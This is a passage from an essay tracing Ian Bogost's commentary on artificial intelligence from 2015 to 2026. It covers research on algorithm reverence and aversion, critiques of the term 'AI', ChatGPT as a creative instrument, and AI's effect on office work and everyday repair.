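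The awe also depended on the task. In the last study, some of the 1,006 participants judged tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, while others judged matching tasks that don't, such as checking the piece's facts. People who knew less about AI were keener to have it write the opinion piece than people who knew more, but less keen to have it check facts. Bogost's examples from 2015, such as finding a route or ranking web pages, look more like fact-checking. The results suggest that ChatGPT would inspire more awe than Google Maps, and they give little support to the idea that people revered Google Maps.

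The believers in these studies also differ from the ones Bogost was criticizing, technology journalists and professors of digital media, who would presumably do well on the test. The researchers measured what people knew without teaching them anything, so the studies can't show that learning how AI works would make anyone less reverent.

One of the seven studies asked about past use instead of attitudes, and Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed its data in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*. The 401 participants had reported how often they used five kinds of AI tool in the previous six months. Tully and colleagues averaged the five answers, but Inouzhe Valdes separated writing assistants like ChatGPT from the other four, which included image generators and meditation apps. For those four, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the test, a little over two questions, had about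 a third lower odds of having tried a tool. For writing assistants the difference was small and could have been chance, although it became clearer when Inouzhe Valdes adjusted for the same personal traits as the original study. For each of the other four tools, between 65 and 78 percent of participants had never used it, so the result mainly shows who had tried them, which is weak evidence of devotion.

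*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) comes closer to testing blind faith. Its 238 participants read invented predictions about their own behaviour, supposedly from an AI, an astrologer or a personality test. They found the AI's predictions highly believable without any evidence that the system worked. Those who believed in the paranormal tended to believe the AI more. However, people who trusted the AI's predictions also tended to trust the personality test's, so some may simply be inclined to believe whatever they read about themselves.

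### Taking a machine's advice

Experiments suggest that people don't readily forgive algorithms' mistakes, which is evidence against the idea that they treat algorithms as gods. Inouzhe Valdes summarizes a 2015 study by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, in which people who saw an algorithm make errors stopped using it, even when it did better than the human alternative. This behavior, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, contradicts Finn's picture of worshippers who ignore the machinery when it shows. It might still fit his idea that people expect mathematical perfection from computers, since someone who expects perfection will take an error badly. To test that explanation, an experimenter would have to ask people what they expected of the algorithm before it made an error.

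Other experiments found the opposite preference, which researchers call algorithm appreciation. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues showed that people estimating numbers gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. That can be reasonable, because algorithms are often good at such estimates. The same year, Noah Castelo and colleagues found that the preference depends on the kind of task. Chiara Longoni and colleagues found that patients resisted medical AI because they thought it would overlook what was unique about them.

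Tully and colleagues repeated part of Castelo's work, asking 1,099 people whether they would prefer a person or an algorithm for 26 tasks, from predicting how funny a joke is to hiring and firing employees. People were again more willing to give the algorithm tasks they saw as a matter of data than tasks they saw as a matter of feeling. Because the answers record only preferences, and not how well the algorithm does each task, they can't show whether anyone trusted it more than it deserved.

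## Bogost on artificial intelligence, 2017 to 2026

In March 2017 Bogost argued in an Atlantic essay that companies and journalists were calling ordinary software AI. Nextgov, a news site about government technology, republished the essay as *‘Artificial Intelligence’ Has Become Meaningless*. Bogost wrote that "AI is no different" from "algorithm", recalling his argument in the 2015 essay that the word had become "a cultural fetish", a technical way of invoking God that turned flawed software into false idols.

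### Filters, kiosks and tennis lines

Bogost wrote that machines in films are called AI because they are sentient, or at least self-aware enough to act with skill and surprise people. The products he had collected did not meet that standard. Google was funding a program called Perspective to spot toxic comments, but simple typos could fool it. A "Tennis Club AI" was a better sensor for line calls. Facebook had announced an AI to detect suicidal thoughts in posts, which Bogost described as little more than a pattern-matching filter that passed posts to human staff. Twitter had started hiding posts from blocked, muted and new accounts, and some journalists concluded that the company was "making its AI smarter."

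The Twitter example is the most convincing, because anyone can see how little the change required. A rule that hides posts from new accounts compares two dates, as the online shop's program did with the broken DVD player. The Facebook example is weaker, because "pattern-matching" describes most of machine learning, including the parts that work very well, and a filter that finds a suicidal person in time is valuable whatever method it uses.

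Bogost also quoted Allison Parrish, who writes bots, for the view that people who say "AI" are really talking about "a computer program someone wrote". Her phrase makes a better substitution exercise than "God" does. Bogost complained that a 2017 report by the consultancy Deloitte claimed AI had "revolutionized" how people live and work but never gave specifics. If Parrish's phrase replaces "AI" in that claim, a reader will want to know which programs are meant and who wrote them.

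Bogost asked Charles Isbell, an AI researcher and then a colleague at Georgia Tech, what the term should mean. Isbell first answered, "Making computers act like they do in the movies." His second answer was more useful: a system deserves the name if it learns over time as its environment changes, and if what it learns to do is interesting enough that people need some effort to learn it. The table below applies these two conditions to some examples. The first three are Bogost's, and the judgments in the last column are open to argument.

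| System | Does it learn as things change? | Do people need effort to learn the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's 2017 rule for new accounts | No | No |
| A robot programmed to assemble cars | No | Yes |
| Netflix's software for compressing video | Yes | Yes |
| A program that learns to recognize faces | Yes | Hardly any |

Bogost used the car robot, which he described as merely automating repetitive work, to illustrate the second condition. But people do have to learn to assemble cars. The robot instead fails because it doesn't learn.

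The face-recognition program is a harder case, and the cognitive scientist Jim Davies raised the problem within weeks in *The “Artificial Intelligence” Name is Doing Just Fine, Thank You*. Isbell's second condition would exclude vision, movement and language, which have been central to AI research for decades and which people learn "effortlessly", as Davies puts it. That word is a little strong, since babies struggle to learn to walk. Still, it would be strange if a program counted as AI when it found tumours in X-rays but not when it was retrained to find cats.

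Davies, who studied at Georgia Tech and says he likes Bogost, had a simpler objection to the list of feeble products: bad paintings don't make the word "painting" meaningless. He also argued that if Bogost can tell that a database filter isn't AI, he must have some idea of what AI is. The remark that the tennis system used "off-the-shelf computer vision" annoyed Davies too, since AI researchers had worked for sixty years to make that technology available.

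Bogost borrowed a second argument from the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan, who called AI a fable "cobbled together from a grab bag of disparate tools and techniques." Davies accepts the description but denies that it matters, since medicine also includes treatments as different as talk therapy and radiation. Bogost's own subject, games, is no more unified. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein used "game" as his example of a word whose uses share a family resemblance but no single definition.

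Davies is right about the title, because the term had a meaning in 2017 and university departments used it every day to decide what to teach. But Davies concedes that people abuse the term to sell things, and most of Bogost's evidence is about that abuse. Bogost himself backed away from the title by the end. Kaplan wanted to replace the term with "anthropic computing", for programs that behave like people or interact with them. Bogost saw the appeal, but he also saw merit in keeping "AI" for the grand machines of science fiction, as a reminder that "today's computer systems are nothing special." This is an odd conclusion for Bogost, because *The Cathedral of Computation* objected to treating algorithms as gods, and he now keeps a godlike idea of AI to make real systems look ordinary.

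### Playing text like an instrument

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. A week later, Bogost (2022) let the program write the first three paragraphs of *ChatGPT Is Dumber Than You Think*. It produced a stern warning from "a critic of technology" that ChatGPT couldn't truly understand human language. Upcarta, a site where people share reading lists, still displays this passage under Bogost's name as the summary of the article. The trick is also uncomfortable for Bogost's profession, because by 2022 the standard criticism of AI was predictable enough for an AI to write.

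Bogost then admitted the trick and called it "a tired trope". His main point, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *ChatGPT Is a Smart Computer’s Impression of a Know-It-All*, was that whether people find prose convincing depends on where they read it. Prose that seems startling when a chatbot produces it seems terrible in a magazine. A teacher may accept the same prose because the essay exists and is competent, and a manager may accept it because the report arrived on time. His point is as much a criticism of schools and offices as of ChatGPT, since it implies that they had been accepting writing that nobody needed to mean.

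Three paragraphs into the essay, the blogger behind Pixel Envy (2022) worried that Bogost was losing his edge. The post called the paragraphs dull for Bogost and for the magazine, but not false. It also compared the essay with Walter Benjamin's classic on art and mechanical reproduction, which holds that even a perfect copy lacks the original's "presence in time and space". The comparison only partly fits, because Benjamin was writing about copies of a particular painting or statue, and a paragraph by ChatGPT usually has no single original.

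The essay's best-known line, which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reposted a year later, is that large language models are "aesthetic instruments rather than epistemological ones". An epistemological instrument, such as a thermometer, helps you find something out, while an aesthetic one, such as a piano, lets you make something and enjoy making it. Bogost compared the models to a "weird, unholy synthesizer" whose buttons sample information, style and meaning, so that a person can play nearly all of written text. Years later, he gave the example of asking ChatGPT for poems about Diet Coke in the style of Hart Crane, an American modernist poet. He doesn't need the poems, but he likes both Crane and Diet Coke and wants to see them from another angle.

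The link to 2015 is an inference here, but an easy one. Bogost had praised games for admitting that they are caricatures, and had warned against treating a computer's output as scripture. Someone who plays a language model like a synthesizer won't treat its output that way. The essay's title makes a separate claim, that ChatGPT is dumb, and neither claim depends on the other. A synthesizer isn't dumb, and a much cleverer model could still be fun to play. The word "rather" is the weak part of the line. People were always going to ask a machine that answers questions for answers, and the advice to play with it does little for someone who wants to know whether two medicines are safe together.

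### More work for everyone

Two months later, in *ChatGPT Is About to Dump More Work on Everyone*, Bogost predicted that AI would add to "hyperemployment", a word he had coined earlier for the way technology gives office workers more to do. Laptops and email let them work around the clock, and software from companies such as SAP and Oracle makes them do purchasing and accounting that specialists used to do. Bogost expected that people would also have to work out whether a person or a machine had written something, and then deal with the bureaucracy that grew up around the checking. The political scientist James Joyner excerpted the piece at length in Outside the Beltway's *Labor Saving Technology That Creates More Work*.

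His evidence came from his own university, where the provost had emailed all faculty about ChatGPT and other staff had organized a roundtable. The rest of his argument was prediction. He expected that a firm hiring a contractor would have to make sure the work wasn't AI-generated, which would lead to a meeting, follow-up emails and perhaps a compulsory webinar. He concluded that "you'll be working for AI."

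Joyner agreed and thought the point familiar. Word processors had turned professors and Marine colonels into typists, and self-service pumps had turned drivers into petrol station attendants. Joyner admitted that complaining about a few emails can sound whiny, but noted that such tasks never appear in a professor's annual appraisal even though somebody has to do them. Joyner also pointed out a gap in Bogost's ending, which assumes that the AI "doesn't simply replace you." One of Joyner's readers raised another, asking whether most businesses outside universities and publishing would care who or what wrote the monthly status report, as long as it did its job. If not, they won't check it, and much of the predicted work disappears.

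Bogost's interest in labour had shifted since 2015, though again this comparison is an inference. The hidden workers in *The Cathedral of Computation* help produce the result by driving the camera cars and guarding the data centres. In his 2023 writing, the hidden workers are the people who receive the result, and their work starts once they have it.

Two of his later essays were calmer. In April 2024, in "AI Has Lost Its Magic", he argued that the novelty had worn off and that this was a sign of the technology taking hold. If he was right, boredom had removed the mystique that his lists of guards and air conditioners were meant to dispel. In the summer of 2025 he wrote about an AI-made band that had more than 850,000 monthly listeners on Spotify, and described the music as "more like nothing". Nick Fetty (2026) of the New York Academy of Sciences reports in *Focusing on “the Experience of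 Doing Things”* that Bogost, at an academy event a year later, was reluctant to blame AI for this. Bogost argued that Spotify had already taught people to use music as a background they could vanish into, so "the table was already set". He handles causes better here than he did with Netflix, because he names an earlier change that helps explain why listeners accepted the new technology, without denying that the technology matters.

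### A leak in the irrigation system

In July 2026 Bogost published *The Small Stuff*, a book about the pleasures of touching and using ordinary things. According to Publishers Weekly, the book argues that technology has "dematerialized" society by taking away such things as paper tickets and gear sticks. In August, however, Bogost (2026) argued in a TIME essay, *Can AI Help Us Connect With the Real World?*, that AI could help people look away from their screens.

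He had told the story behind a similar argument in April, on a podcast for which TWiT published a machine-made transcript, *Intelligent Machines 867 transcript* (2026). When his lawn irrigation system leaked, he showed an AI a picture of the part, followed its instructions, and fixed it. He said YouTube would have given him advertisements and a long video to search through, and Reddit an argument from eight years ago. He said that AI isn't always right but often is, and that it had led him to handle a part of his home he had never really touched, which he called "kind of magical."

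This was a large change from his position in 2022. Mending a pipe requires a correct answer, so Bogost was using a language model as an epistemological instrument, and it worked. When the host reminded him that he had once called ChatGPT a toy, he replied that it "was always going to become a tool" and was still a toy as well, so he no longer presented the two as alternatives.

The repair also looks a lot like hyperemployment, because a computer made it possible for Bogost, a professor, to do a job that a specialist might have done. He had described that sort of work as a burden in 2023 but enjoyed it in 2026, probably because this time nobody made him do it. He added that he didn't know whether AI pushes people into the physical world in general, and one leak isn't enough evidence to tell.

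Bogost teaches a class on programming the Atari 2600, a 1977 games console with 128 bytes of working memory. Students write in the processor's own low-level instructions. A couple of years earlier, he had told them that AI couldn't do this. "And now you kind of can," he said. Some students had handed in code so unlike what he had taught that he knew it came from AI. He then had to talk to them about it, a small example of the extra work he had predicted. He thought they had used AI to relieve pressure because they were anxious and overloaded, not because they had bad character. He worried that students could produce working code without understanding it.

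Other remarks in the same interview would have bothered Bogost in 2015. He was glad that AI companies had trained their models on his books, because a writer can't control what readers do with a book, and he marvelled that a computer would "read and understand them". He set aside the copying of pirated files as a somewhat different matter. But the people who wrote the training text are among the hidden workers behind a language model. Bogost once wanted shoppers to think about the labour that goes into a rubber duck, so he might have been expected to say more about these writers.

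Bogost hasn't changed his view of models. The podcast's panel asked him about world models, AI systems that researchers hope will learn how the physical world behaves, somewhat as a toddler does. He replied that when he started building simulations, everyone knew they were representations, and that a world model is one too. In New York he said that a language model's output, however much text it is based on, is still "a take on the world".

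Bogost also changed his reading of Alan Turing to fit his later views. In 2017 he gave the usual account of Turing's imitation game, in which a machine counts as intelligent if it can pass for a human. In 2026 he argued that many people misread the game, and that the better question is whether a machine can act like something else in a compelling way, as a spreadsheet acts like a paper ledger. This reading of Turing is debatable, though the idea describes Bogost's own career quite well.

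### "Nothing special" in 2026

Bogost makes three deflationary claims about AI that he seldom separates: people overpraise it, it is weak, and people make it. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, people make bridges that aren't weak, and a strong medicine can still be advertised dishonestly.

The claim that AI is weak has held up worst. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that the equations can "blow up", meaning that speeds become infinite, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth, and a computer checked the proof. Isbell asked for a task that takes people some effort to learn, and mathematicians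 had failed at this one for generations. The proof is also not a caricature in Bogost's sense, because a complete proof leaves out nothing that the theorem needs.

When Bogost wrote that "today's" systems were nothing special, he meant those of 2017. But even for that year he picked easy examples, such as a tennis sensor, and left out AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that would have been a far harder case for him. In 2016 AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, partly by learning from games against itself.

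"Nothing special" can also mean that computers are ordinary human products, and the proof doesn't contradict that. Bogost went on to call them apparatuses "made by people, running software made by people", and he granted them "feats" as well as flaws. The dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes result even supports his view because, whoever is right, "AI solved it" leaves out the people involved, much as "the algorithm changed" leaves out the people at Google. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival AI company. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

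Spending on AI also supports Bogost. Fortune (November 2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. This is the inventory in *The Cathedral of Computation* on an enormous scale. It is also a better inventory than the original, because the computing that a company puts into training a model affects what the model can do, and a security guard does not.

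Overpraise is harder to measure, and strong results don't show whether AI is overpraised. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), trace today's debates to the science fiction of the 1990s, when the novelist Vernor Vinge urged readers to prepare for the singularity. They call it "a scandal" that this dream still shapes discussion. Bogost had also argued that people's expectations of AI are rooted in science fiction. But a prediction that starts in a novel can still come true, so its origin is a reason to look for evidence but can't replace that evidence.

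People do make AI, but that fact explains less than it did in 2017. Parrish's phrase "a computer program someone wrote" fits Twitter's filter. With a language model, people write the training program and choose the text, but the training sets billions of numbers that nobody wrote. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects on similar grounds to treating AI as a "normal" technology like electricity, because AI is "far more unknowable". Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that the team was turning to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. In 2015 Bogost recommended looking behind the word "algorithm" at the parts, but Anthropic's researchers can inspect every part of their own model and still can't fully explain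 what it does.

The makers of a language model are still responsible for what it does, just as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite without being able to explain the dog's brain. In 2017 Bogost asked that people understand services such as Google and Facebook as "particular implementations of software in corporations". That description also fits a language model, even when nobody can say why it gave a certain answer, because somebody at the company decided it was ready to sell.
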